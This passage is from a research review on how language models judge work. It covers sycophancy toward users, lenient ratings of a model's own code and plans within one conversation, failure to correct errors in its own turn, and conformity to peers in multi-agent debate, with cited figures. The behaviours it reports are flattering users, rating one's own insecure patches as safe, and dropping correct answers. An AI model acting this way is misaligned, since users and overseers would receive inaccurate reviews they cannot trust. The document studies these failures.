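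This is good evidence that the models weren't agreeing just because the user was watching, but the habit could still have started as a way to win approval. If training has taught a model to agree with users, it may keep agreeing even when no user can see the answer. The researchers also told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness would affect their score, so even the visible condition may have given them less reason to please the user than an ordinary chat would.

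Claude Sonnet 5's results in the two studies also favour the account based on evidence. It adopted 78% of users' suggested answers on exam questions but did not favour the user's side in personal disputes. Sycophancy alone should have led it to favour the user's side too. One difference is that the exam prompts included an answer, which the model could treat as evidence, while the first-person and third-person versions of each dispute described the same events.

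Other results fit the approval account better. The models gave more weight to a claim from the user than to one from a neutral third party, although neither came with any support. This might be reasonable if a user who volunteers an answer has thought about the question more than the third party has, but nothing in the prompts indicated this.

A stronger objection comes from the tests on the two small models, in which some users expressed a wish instead of a belief, such as "I really want the answer to be B". A wish is no evidence that B is correct, yet Qwen gave way to wishes 73.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the original statements of belief or doubt. Llama gave way to both at about the same rate. Some of the wishes were close to instructions ("Please let it be B"), so the models may have been following instructions, but that would still mean they were not just weighing evidence.

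Studies of training only partly support the approval account. Human raters do favor agreeable answers, but less consistently than the account suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three collections of human preferences between answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in the second collection and 1.5 in the third. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example when the user's claim was true.

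Sycophancy may also begin before developers use such ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. On each of three tests, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic before preference training as they were after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. However, other models that had been through preference training wrote much of the earlier training material, so the sycophancy could have come from them.

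Shapira and colleagues' account explains more of the evidence on factual claims, especially the influence of professors, textbooks and tools. It is less convincing for praise. A reviewer learns very little about a plan's quality from "I wrote this plan", so too much trust in evidence doesn't easily explain a warmer review. A wish to please, or imitation of how people politely respond to each other's work, explains it more naturally, though the experiments don't distinguish between these two.

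### Author, advocate or messenger

A user who pastes in a proposal may have written it, may want it adopted, or may only be passing it on. Users often don't say which, so the model must guess. The experiments mostly used exam questions, personal disputes and short arguments rather than proposals, so applying their results to these three roles is an inference.

A model will most likely praise a plan more if the user says "I wrote plan X", particularly if the next sentence is "What do you think?" The model may still list the plan's faults, so the list is probably more informative than the compliments. The model also has less opportunity to flatter the user when asked whether any records will go missing than when asked whether the plan is good.

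A user can advocate for a plan without having written it. One who says "I think we should go with X, because the copy will catch everything" is stating both a preference and a factual claim. The model may then accept the claim and stop looking for the missing records. Sharma and colleagues found that models gave warmer feedback when users merely said they liked a text, and the tests on wishes suggest that a user's hope that the plan is sound could also influence some models.

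A user who is passing on someone else's work might say, "A colleague sent me this." The closest comparison is the neutral third party, whose claims carried less weight than the user's own. But if the user says that the database company's engineers wrote a plan, the model may trust its claims more than if the user had written it. If the user says that a rival model wrote it, the grade may fall, as in the earlier experiments with labels.

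The user's report of a test could matter more than any of these roles. A statement like "We did a trial run and no records were missing" resembles the reported tool result, which persuaded most models nearly as well as a result from the tool itself. A model that accepts the statement without asking what the trial covered may miss that nobody was using the website during the trial.

When a message doesn't reveal the user's role, a model may draw on stored information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. If a profile describes the user as the firm's database engineer, the model could treat a colleague's plan as the user's own and soften criticism that the user would have welcomed.

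A more stubborn reviewer may help some users but not others. On the exam questions, Claude Opus 5 gave way far less often than Claude Sonnet 5. If the same is true of plans, Opus would be less likely to believe an author who wrongly insists that X will catch every record, but it might also dismiss one who correctly explains that the website will be offline during the copy.

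## Why is a model's review of its own work in the same conversation unreliable?

A model corrects fewer errors in a text when the conversation presents it as the model's own reply than when the same text comes from the user. It also tends to overrate code it wrote earlier in the same conversation, especially when the code is wrong. Where a text appears usually matters more than what the model is told about who wrote it.

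### What the model has in front of it

In an ordinary chat, the marker that assigns a turn to the assistant is the main sign that the model wrote a passage. A developer can put this marker on text the model didn't write, and many of the experiments rely on this.

In same-conversation review, a model reviews its work in the conversation where it produced it. If a model has just written a plan for moving a firm's database and the user asks "Is this plan sound?", the conversation contains the original request, the plan in an assistant turn, any reasons the model gave for it, and the new question. If the user instead pastes the plan into a new conversation, that conversation contains only the plan and the question, both in a user turn. The two reviews could differ because of the marker that labels the plan's turn as the assistant's or the user's, or because the new conversation lacks the earlier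 history. To isolate the marker's effect, an experimenter has to keep everything else the same.

### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same errors in the model's turn and in the user's, then counted how often the model still reached the right answer. One item asks what 1 + 1 is and continues, "The answer is 3." In one version, the wrong answer begins the model's reply, and the model can continue from there. In the other, it is part of the user's message, and the model replies to it.

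If *A*ₘ is the share of right answers when the error is in the model's turn, and *A*ᵤ is the share when it is in the user's, then

blind spot = 1 − *A*ₘ / *A*ᵤ.

A blind spot of 0 means the position makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. Dividing by *A*ᵤ accounts for errors the model can't correct even when the user makes them.

Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 99.7% of the simplest questions when the error was in the user's turn, but only 42.7% when the error was in its own turn. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was therefore about 57% on these questions (1 − 0.427/0.997). It was about 33% on school maths problems and 34% on harder ones, for an average of 41.4%.

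The average for 14 open-weight models that answer without a separate reasoning stage was 64.5%. They did much better when Tsui added the single word "Wait" after the error in their own turn:

| Type of question | Right answers, error in user's turn | Right answers, error in model's turn | Right answers, error in model's turn plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
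| School maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could correct most of these errors but didn't do so unprompted. But "Wait" also hints that something is wrong. Every item contained an error, so the figures don't show how often the word would make a model abandon a correct answer.

The 64.5% also doesn't measure how many of a model's real mistakes a user could fix by pasting them into a new message, because Tsui inserted these errors and many were easy to spot. When Tsui showed small models their own real mistakes in a user turn, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. In the other cases, they may not have known the right answer. Larger models might correct more.

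### When someone asks for a check

In Tsui's main test, nobody asked the models to check anything. A model that has already written "The answer is 3" may treat its reply as finished, whereas a user's message calls for a response. This could explain part of the blind spot.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's written reasoning. They then told the model to audit its reasoning and explicitly identify any wrong result. In other runs, they gave the same instruction but first repeated the false statement in a user message, a tool's output or a note from the system's memory.

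This table shows how often five models explicitly rejected the false statement in maths problems, with 30 problems per model:

| Model | Statement only in the model's reasoning | Statement repeated in a user message |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67% | 73% |

Gemini's change is too small to distinguish from chance. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, at least one way of repeating the statement produced a significant improvement.

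Repeating a statement also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues ran a control that repeated it in the model's own reasoning. This raised the rejection rate by only 6.7 points, which was not significant. Warning the model about its own errors didn't work well either. Qwen rejected the false statement in 3% of cases when told that its earlier thoughts might contain errors and in none when told that its arithmetic might be wrong, compared with 70% when the statement was in a memory note.

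These percentages measure how often the model pointed out the error, not how often it solved the problem. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false statement, and repeating the statement made no significant difference to their final answers. A review that doesn't mention the error still fails the person who asked for it, because the error stays in the work. Chen and colleagues used only problems on which the model had failed to correct the error before the audit, so the rates don't apply to everyday work.

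### Do models see too few corrections in training?

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The people who write example answers for models usually supply polished ones, and raters prefer answers without false starts. As a result, few assistant turns in the training data contain a mistake followed by its correction.

To test this, Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in collections of training examples. In five ordinary collections, the typical example contained none. In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Some of this difference must be because reasoning examples are much longer. But reasoning models also had little or no blind spot, which is what we would expect if the explanation were right.

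Tsui then trained Llama 3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, and its average blind spot fell by 76.0%. The model solved 36.3% of school maths problems when the error was in its own turn, up from 1.9%, and 55.6% when the error was in the user's turn, down from 65.2%. That drop also reduces the blind spot, so the 76.0% somewhat overstates the improvement. Training on such examples can remove most of the blind spot, but this doesn't prove that their absence caused it, because the examples also taught the model to reason for longer.

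The marker at the start of the turn has its own effect. Tsui compared the activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads) of two small models when the same error was in the user's turn and when it was in the model's. When Llama processed an error in its own turn, shifting its activations towards those for the user's turn raised its success on school maths from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. Random shifts of the same size had almost no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work differently.

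Another explanation, from Chen and colleagues, is that training mostly rewards models for responding to what others send them, so a model has little practice in treating a line of its own reasoning as a claim it can reject. The two explanations are compatible, since examples of self-correction would give the model that practice. But a failure to mention errors can't explain all of Tsui's results, because the models often gave the wrong final answer.

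### Models rating their own code

A reviewer often has to judge a whole piece of work rather than find one false statement. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on four coding and tool-use datasets. The models rated how correct or risky a piece of code or an action was, usually from 0 to 10.

The clearest evidence comes from the coding task, where tests could show whether the model's ratings were right. A model wrote patches (changes to a program's code) to fix reported bugs in real software, and the researchers ran each project's tests to see which patches worked. The model rated the patches in three set-ups. In the first, it saw the patch in a user turn of a new conversation. In the second, it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. In the third, the patch was in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating.

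Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would give 0.5.

| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC |
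|---|---|
| In a user turn of a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In the reply that contained the patch | 0.89 |
| After an earlier assistant turn | 0.92 |

When a model rates its patches in a new conversation, it scores a random failing patch above a random working one about 1% of the time. This rises to 11% when it rates each patch in the same reply that contains it, and to 8% when it does so in a later turn of the same conversation.

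The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working patches. This may be partly because working patches that already had high ratings had little room to rise. The gap between the ratings of good and bad patches still narrowed, and a user can't restore it by subtracting a point from every rating.

The other datasets showed similar leniency. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented the patch as its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

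When Khullar and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer before rating the security of code, its bias didn't consistently shrink. This test covered only one model, so others may respond differently. Tsui's different result, that reasoning models have little or no blind spot, may be due to the different tasks. A model can find an arithmetic error by recalculating the sum, but it can reason at length about a patch's security and still judge it too kindly.

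### Position and real authorship

Position alone had much less effect on ratings of code. When the patch in the assistant turn came from another model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The leniency was strongest when the model had written the code itself, which suggests the model recognised something in the text or found it familiar.

Khullar and colleagues name Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge for this comparison in their text, but their chart shows GPT-5 rating its own patches and Claude rating GPT-5's. If the chart is right, the difference in AUROC could come from using different judges. In a broader comparison of many pairs of judges and writers, models were still most lenient when judging their own work.

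In Tsui's experiment, by contrast, the models left errors uncorrected even though someone else had inserted them. This may be because a request for a rating makes a model evaluate the text, while Tsui's models could continue from it without doing so. Chen and colleagues found that position had a large effect even when they asked for a check, but they asked the model to find one false statement in its reasoning, not to grade finished work.

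A model's accuracy as a reviewer can depend on whether it actually wrote the work, so a test on other people's work can be misleading. A developer might test a model on a fixed set of patches by other programmers, find that it separates good from bad almost perfectly, and then use it to review patches it wrote itself, where it does worse.

### Stated and implied authorship

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether telling a model who wrote a patch changes its rating. They put an insecure patch in a user turn and told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or said nothing about the author. The model's average ratings typically differed by less than 0.5 points out of 10 across these three conditions. When its own patch was in an assistant turn, the model rated the patch as clearly less harmful than in any of the three.

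This seems to conflict with the experiments by Chae and colleagues, in which the words "your own selection" raised grades compared with "another language model". But the effects are of similar size once each is expressed as a share of its scale:

| Study | Work being judged | Effect of stated authorship | Share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Selections of story elements | 0.43 points, from 1 to 7 | 7% |
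| Chae and colleagues | Research proposals | 0.20 points, from 1 to 10 | 2% |
| Khullar and colleagues | Insecure patches | Typically under 0.5 points, from 0 to 10 | Under 5% |

The label's effect on research proposals is compatible with the findings of Khullar and colleagues. The effect is measurable, but it would fit easily within the differences they describe as small compared with the effect of implied authorship.

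The larger effect on story selections may come from the task. No set of story elements is correct, so a judge has little besides taste to weigh against the label, whereas an insecure patch contains a flaw the judge can identify. Chae and colleagues didn't test work with verifiable answers or authorship implied by the conversation, so their results don't show how either affects judgments.

Telling a model who wrote an argument can affect its answer even when the question has a correct one. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to exam questions. In a new conversation, each model answered a question correctly and then saw its own argument for a wrong option. Models abandoned their correct answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average when told that they had produced the reasoning in an earlier session. The increase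 was 7.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B, the most affected model.

According to that label, the model had produced the reasoning when asked the same question, which suggests that it had once reached a different conclusion. A model could reasonably treat this as a sign that its current answer was doubtful, because it hadn't been told that the researchers had ordered it to argue for the wrong option. The result is also a count of changed answers, so a small shift in confidence can have a visible effect when a model is close to switching answers.

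An assistant turn presents a text as the model's earlier reply to the user, and if the model did write it, the wording is also familiar. The sentence "you wrote this" only adds a claim about a text that otherwise appears to be the user's. This difference may be why implied authorship affects ratings of code more than stated authorship does, though the experiments don't establish the mechanism.

### The same plan in two conversations

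A model can therefore be lenient towards its work in one place and harsh towards the same text in another. If it wrote plan X and the user asks for a review in the same conversation, it may overlook the records that the website adds during the copy. If the user then pastes plan X into a new conversation and says that another AI wrote it, a harsher review is more likely, both because the plan is no longer in an assistant turn and because that label tends to lower grades. However, the experiments tested code, exam questions and stories, not database plans.

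The model bases each verdict on the text in the conversation, and the two conversations contain different text. The experiments can therefore be explained without assuming that the model hid its real opinion in the first review. In the coding test, the verdict from the new conversation was more accurate, but a harsher review of a plan could also list faults that don't exist.

Placing work in the assistant turn doesn't always make a model more lenient, either. Khullar and colleagues showed models essays they had not written, presented as their own. In the ranking of ten models, seven then rated the essays as more harmful, by up to 2.42 points for Gemma 3 27B, while Claude 3.5 Haiku rated them 0.74 points less harmful. Khullar and colleagues write that shifts in the model's own favour were more common, which doesn't match this ranking, so the essay result is uncertain.

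Asking for a second review in the same conversation is unlikely to help much. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found that a review in a new session was better than a second review in the original session, but not clearly better than a single review in the original session. The experiments on turns all used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may have seen more examples of self-correction in training. If they have, and Tsui's explanation is right, they should be better at noticing a slip in their own reasoning, but they could still overrate a finished plan.

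## Why does a model give up its own proposal when shown another?

A model that calls a rival's plan better than its own may be right, but experiments suggest several other reasons for the switch. Some models change many of their answers when someone just asks them to reconsider. Models also adopt other participants' wrong answers, though studies disagree on whether this happens because the prompt identifies who gave each answer. Nobody has tested the whole sequence in which a model proposes a plan, sees another and gives up its own, so any explanation of a particular case is partly guesswork.

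### From one plan to the other

In a typical case, a user asks model A for a plan to move a company's database, and A writes plan X. The user gives the same request to model B, often pasting in X as well, and B writes plan Y. The user then returns to the first conversation, pastes in Y and asks which plan is better. A replies that Y is stronger, lists what is missing from X and offers to adopt Y.

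This is a little surprising, because models tend to overrate work from earlier in the same conversation and to spot more errors in a user's turn than in their own. Both habits should favour X. These are the likeliest things to outweigh them:

| Possible cause | What would reveal it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Y is better, perhaps because B built on X | Blind reviewers prefer Y, but not when B writes without seeing X | None for this case |
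| Y is longer or comes last | A's preference disappears when the user shortens Y or shows it first | Tests on other kinds of work, with mixed results |
| Y looks like the user's choice | A's verdict changes when the user says they would rather keep X | Tests on users' beliefs and opinions, not on rival plans |
| The question asks for faults in X | A finds just as many faults in Y when asked the same question about it | Indirect, from reviews of scientific papers |
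| A changes its answer whenever someone asks again | A abandons X when asked to reconsider, with no rival plan in view | Tests on exam questions |
| A gives more weight to work labelled as another's | A's verdict changes when the labels are removed or swapped | Tests on exam questions, with conflicting results |
| A has a negative self-preference | In a blind test, A ranks its own plans lower than other judges do | Tests on several kinds of work, which found it in only a few models |

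Model B's proposal, Y, could be better than model A's proposal, X, even if B is no more capable than A. If B saw X, it could keep the steps that worked and add what was missing, while A had to start from nothing. The user is also more likely to bring Y back to A if Y looks good. Both points are inference, but the user can check the first by asking B for a plan in a new conversation that doesn't include X.

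The order of the plans is a less likely explanation. X came first, and the judges in Couch's experiment favoured the first answer, so the same bias would have helped X.

A model asked for criticism can object to good work too. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, asked four models to review 200 articles published in journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. In 75.6% of the 800 reviews, the model recommended major revision or rejection, though the rate ranged from 17.5% to 100% between models. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each article, the models caught it 17.0 to 60.5% of the time. If A is asked "What did you miss in X?", its list of faults may therefore leave out the real problem. But the experiment didn't test a more neutral request, and some of the published articles may deserve major revision.

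Only some models could be switching because they are biased against their own work. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), most models scored their own answers higher than their peers did, but several scored them about the same as their peers did, or lower.

### Changing an answer without seeing another

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model changes its answer without seeing an alternative. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again in three separate runs. In one it only reconsidered, in another it saw the other copies' answers, and in the third it also saw their reasoning.

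| What the copy saw | Share of answers that changed |
|---|---|
| No other answers | 37.0% |
| The other copies' answers | 46.9% |
| Their answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

GPT-4o changed some of its answers after seeing its peers' answers. It also changed more than half of those when it saw no peer answers, though not always to the same option. Looking only at the run with peers would probably have led to a large overestimate of their influence.

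To isolate the influence of other copies of GPT-4o, Hao and colleagues looked at the 3,277 answers that the model kept when it reconsidered on its own. When it saw the other copies' answers, it switched to one of them in 29.3% of these cases. It went from wrong to right 349 times, from right to wrong 295 times, and from one wrong answer to another 316 times.

The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked explicitly to reconsider. The rate varies even more between models. When shown no peer answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers on disputed questions, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

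A user can run the same control by asking A to reconsider X before showing it Y, the rival plan. If A rewrites X without having seen Y, its later preference for Y is weak evidence that Y is better. The 37% doesn't apply to plans in general, because GPT-4o is an old model and its own copies disagreed on these questions.

### Following a peer or keeping one's own answer

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied how much a model's choice depends on knowing which answer is its own. In their multi-agent debates, five copies of a model (called agents) each answered a question, read one other agent's answer and then answered again. The prompt introduced the agent's earlier answer as "your most recent opinion" and the other answer as another agent's opinion.

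When the two answers differ, the agent can switch to the peer's answer, keep its own or give a third. The researchers call the share of disagreements in which it switches to the peer's answer *conformity*, and the share in which it keeps its own *obstinacy*. On medical exam questions, Qwen2.5-32B's conformity was 80.0% and its obstinacy was 19.2%.

A high conformity doesn't by itself show a bias towards peers, because an agent may find the peer's answer more plausible. Choi and colleagues therefore describe the choice with a simple model. Before reading the two answers, the agent has some belief in each, *α* for its own and *α*′ for the peer's. Reading them adds a weight *w* to its own answer and *w*′ to the peer's. If *T* is the total belief in all the options afterwards, then

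conformity − obstinacy = [(*α*′ − *α*) + (*w*′ − *w*)] / *T*.

The first bracket is the difference in belief and the second is the effect of identity. Suppose an agent starts with 3 units of belief in its own answer and 1 in the peer's, then adds 1 for its own answer and 5 for the peer's. Its own answer now has 4 of the 10 units and the peer's has 6, so the agent switches 60% of the time, even though it began by favouring its own answer three to one.

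To estimate the effect of identity, the researchers removed the labels. The agent then saw two answers in random order, "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2", and could not know that one was its own. In the example, the same 6 units would be split equally, so the agent would switch only 40% of the time. The difference between conformity and obstinacy falls from +0.2 with labels to −0.2 without them. The *identity bias coefficient* is the first figure minus the second, here +0.4. A positive coefficient means that the labels made the agent more likely to adopt its peer's answer, and a negative one means that they made it more likely to keep its own.

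| Model | Graduate science | Medicine | Sentence completion | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.331 | +0.408 | +0.539 | +0.220 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.262 | +0.584 | +0.311 | +0.092 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | +0.098 | +0.307 | +0.252 | +0.080 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.076 | +0.200 | +0.249 | +0.079 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.087 | −0.015 | +0.100 | −0.145 |

Models deferred to the peer more often than they kept their own answer in 18 of the 20 cases, and both exceptions involved Mistral-7B. With labels, Mistral kept its own answer to disputed maths problems 53.5% of the time and switched to its peer's 23.3% of the time. Four of the five models had their lowest coefficient on maths, perhaps because a model can redo a calculation instead of relying on either answer.

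The small coefficients may be noise. Without labels, nothing distinguishes an agent's own answer from its copy's, so conformity and obstinacy should be equal apart from chance. They still differed by 0.157 for Llama on medicine and for Mistral on maths. Eleven of the 20 coefficients are larger than that in magnitude, and all 11 are positive. The evidence for deference is good for the two Qwen models and weaker for the others. The evidence that Mistral tends to keep its own answer is weak.

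In other versions of the experiment, the coefficients grew in a second round of debate and shrank when the agents had different roles, such as doctor or programmer. On medical questions, agents followed the doctor in 52% of disagreements and a general assistant in 64%, though the two roles were about equally accurate. When Qwen2.5-7B faced four dissenting peers instead of one, its coefficient fell on every set of questions, although Choi and colleagues write in their main text that the bias can grow with the number of peers.

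### Helpful and harmful changes without labels

Removing the labels reduced harmful changes more than helpful ones in most cases. With Qwen2.5-32B on medicine, agents that had the right answer went wrong after seeing a wrong one 64.3% less often, while agents that had the wrong answer corrected themselves after seeing the right one only 14.9% less often.

These are relative changes, but the actual rates can be roughly estimated by assuming that one of the two answers was right in every disagreement. Because the agents are copies, each was equally likely to be right, so the average of the harmful and helpful rates should equal the conformity, which was 80.0% with labels and 51.2% without. Removing the labels would then have lowered the harmful rate from about 68% to 24% and the helpful rate from about 92% to 78%.

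On these figures, an agent's accuracy on disputed questions would have risen from about 62% to 77%. But the accuracy of the group's majority vote barely changed in the three models for which the researchers report it. They argue that this is unsurprising because removing labels gives the agents no new evidence. That argument fits poorly with the finding that harmful changes fell more than helpful ones. Another possible reason is that the agents agreed on most questions, and the majority was often right on the rest without any debate.

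Removing labels can also lead a model to give up a correct answer. The researchers examined five cases in which Llama kept a correct answer with labels but gave it up without them. In four, it had given the answers equal weight and accepted the wrong one.

### Did the labels cause the deference?

The two prompts that Choi and colleagues compared differed in more than the labels. With labels, the agent's own answer always came first and the peer's last, while the order was random without them. The labelled prompt also ended with an instruction to "consider these agents' opinions". The agent might have switched because it read the peer's answer last, or because it took this instruction as a request to follow its peer.

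In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of labels from the effect of order. They took debates between three copies of a small model, swapped the text labelled as the agent's own with a peer's text, and independently varied the order of the texts. They then measured the probability of each answer before the agent wrote any reasoning.

Order had almost no effect, but labels had a large one, in the opposite direction to what Choi and colleagues found. Labelling a text as the agent's own roughly doubled the odds that Qwen3.5-9B would give that text's answer, tripled them for Llama 3.1-8B and nearly quadrupled them for Gemma 4 E4B. This fits Chae and colleagues' finding that the words "your own selection" raised grades.

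Llama 3.1-8B is in both studies, so the choice of model can't fully explain the conflict. Another possible reason is that the agents in the earlier study reasoned before they answered, and this reasoning may have led them to adopt the peer's view. But reasoning can't fully explain the conflict either. Batra and colleagues found that when Qwen changed its answer after reading its peers' responses, 65% of the new answers were already its most likely answer before it wrote any reasoning. The figures were 52% for Llama and 49% for Gemma. When agents changed their answers without seeing any peers' responses, the figures were 22% for Qwen, 35% for Llama and 13% for Gemma.

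Two other studies also cast doubt on labels as the main cause. In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026), agents analysed political discourse. The GPT agents still moved towards their peers when the names were hidden, apparently because of the arguments. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), several scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't. For this model, at least, seeing its earlier answer seems to have been a strong reason to keep it.

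*Silent Dissent* also examined the models' activations when they gave in. To name the capital of the country where a composer was born, for example, a model first has to work out the country. Models that gave the group's wrong answer often still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer, so a model's answer can change more than its internal computation does.

A model's explanation of why the other proposal is better is weak evidence of why it switched, since many switches seem to happen before the model writes any reasons. The arguments in the other proposal probably do matter. When Batra and colleagues showed Qwen3.5-9B only a peer's reasoning, it had about twice the effect of the answer alone. But persuasive reasoning can also be wrong. In an experiment by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o changed 487 answers to a peer's answer only when it could see the peers' reasoning.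 Of these, 146 went from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong.

### Ideas that disappear in a council

A model can also drop the best part of its plan when it merges several proposals. Krishnan (2026), in *LLM councils show groupthink*, tested this on eight strategy problems and eight writing tasks. Several models answered each one separately, and three methods were each used to produce a final answer from their responses. In the first, another model blended the answers. The second was based on Karpathy's council, with peer review and a chairman. In the third, a selector picked the best answer.

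Krishnan had Claude Sonnet break the answers into separate ideas and grouped those that meant the same thing. Two judges then rated the ideas without knowing which model had proposed them or whether a council had kept them. He counted how many of the highly rated ideas reached the final answer:

| Method | Good ideas from one model | Good ideas from several models |
|---|---|---|
| Blending | 22% | Not stated |
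| Peer review and chairman | 24% | About a third |
| Selecting one answer | 37% | 24% |

One of the lost ideas, from a plan for recovering damaged data, was to ask users to confirm doubtful details, such as their delivery address, the next time they logged in.

Krishnan concludes that peer review further favours ideas that several models share. His evidence is limited because he had few good shared ideas to count. The selector also kept fewer of the shared ideas, which seems odd because an answer picked at random is twice as likely to contain an idea that appears in two answers as an idea that appears in one. The selector may have favoured unusual answers, or the numbers may be too small to trust.

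The loss of about three-quarters of the good single-model ideas is a firmer result, but peer review didn't cause it, since plain blending lost just as many. A final answer of normal length also can't include every idea. The experiment measured which ideas reached the final answer, not whether any model gave up its own view, so it is only indirect evidence about the usual case. If A offers to merge X and Y, the user may want to check whether the merged version leaves out anything useful from X.

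Long debates can also make agreement look more informative than it is. After 12 rounds of debate, the three agents in the experiments by Batra and colleagues agreed on 94 to 99% of the questions they had initially disputed, compared with about 36% when they reconsidered without seeing one another. The researchers estimated how many independent voters the three agents were equivalent to. The formula is 3/(1 + 2*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' being right. It gives 3 for independent agents and 1 for agents that are always right or wrong together. After the debates, the result was between 1.02 and 1.07. A user who carries plans back and forth until A and B agree may also have little more than one independent opinion.

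### When giving way improves accuracy

Suppose A answers 90% of questions correctly and B 70%, and that their errors are independent, so B is no more likely to be wrong when A is wrong. The four possible outcomes are:

| Who is right | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 63% |
| Only A | 27% |
| Only B | 7% |
| Neither | 3% |

Let *h* be the share of cases in which A gives way when only A is right, and *c* the share in which it gives way when only B is right. A's final accuracy, in percent, is then

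90 − 27*h* + 7*c*.

If A gives way in half of all disagreements, regardless of which model is right, it loses 13.5 percentage points and gains 3.5, so its accuracy falls to 80%. If it gives way in 80% of the cases where only B is right and 10% of those where only A is right, it gains 5.6 points and loses 2.7, so its accuracy rises to 92.9%. Giving way therefore helps A only if A does it more often when B is right.

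In this example, A has to be almost four times as likely to give way when B is right as when B is wrong (27/7 ≈ 3.9) to keep its accuracy from falling. The GPT-4o agents fell far short of this ratio. When they could see the reasoning, they gave up a wrong answer for a peer's right one 40.4% of the time and a right answer for a peer's wrong one 32.1% of the time, after an adjustment for how many peers supported each answer. At these rates, A's accuracy would fall to about 84%. With the rough estimates for Qwen2.5-32B, it would fall to about 78% with labels and 89% without them, so even without labels A would do slightly better to ignore B.

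The GPT-4o and Qwen agents were shown answers from equally accurate copies of themselves. When agents are equally accurate, an agent gains accuracy as long as it switches to right answers more often than to wrong ones. The same tendency to switch can therefore help a model that is debating its equal but harm one that is shown a weaker model's answers.

Shared errors make it even harder for A to benefit. A is 20 points more accurate than B, so the share of questions on which only A is right is always 20 points larger than the share on which only B is right. If A and B often make the same mistakes, B might be the only one right on just 3% of questions, and A on 23%. To benefit, A would then have to be nearly eight times as likely to give way when only B is right as when only A is right.

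The result reverses if A is the weaker model. With A at 70% and B at 90%, giving way in half of all disagreements raises A's accuracy to 80%, and always giving way raises it to 90%. A then doesn't need to judge individual answers, because B's better record makes B more likely to be right. In the three small models that Batra and colleagues tested, a peer's stated track record affected answers more than whether the prompt called the peer a professor. All three trusted a professor with a poor record less than a peer with no description.

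Users seldom have a record of how well two models plan database migrations, and a plan is rarely right or wrong as a whole. A model's own plan may have a safer way to undo the move, while the other model's plan accounts for data the website writes during the copy. The first model can accept that point without giving up its own plan.

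## Does a different model find errors that self-review misses?

A different model often finds errors that the original model misses in its own work, but it also misses many of the same ones and can introduce errors into correct work. The benefit seems to depend at least as much on the reviewer's ability as on its being a different model. When ten recent models were asked to tell correct code from incorrect code, even the best did only a little better than chance.

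### Fixed drafts and broken drafts

In cross-model review, a different model reviews the work. In fresh-session review, the same model reviews it in a new conversation, without the history. Either reviewer can correct a wrong draft or make a correct draft wrong, which is called a regression. Counting only the errors a reviewer finds leaves out regressions.

Suppose that a share *p* of the writer's drafts are correct, and that the reviewer breaks a share *b* of the correct drafts and fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones. Then

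final pass rate = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

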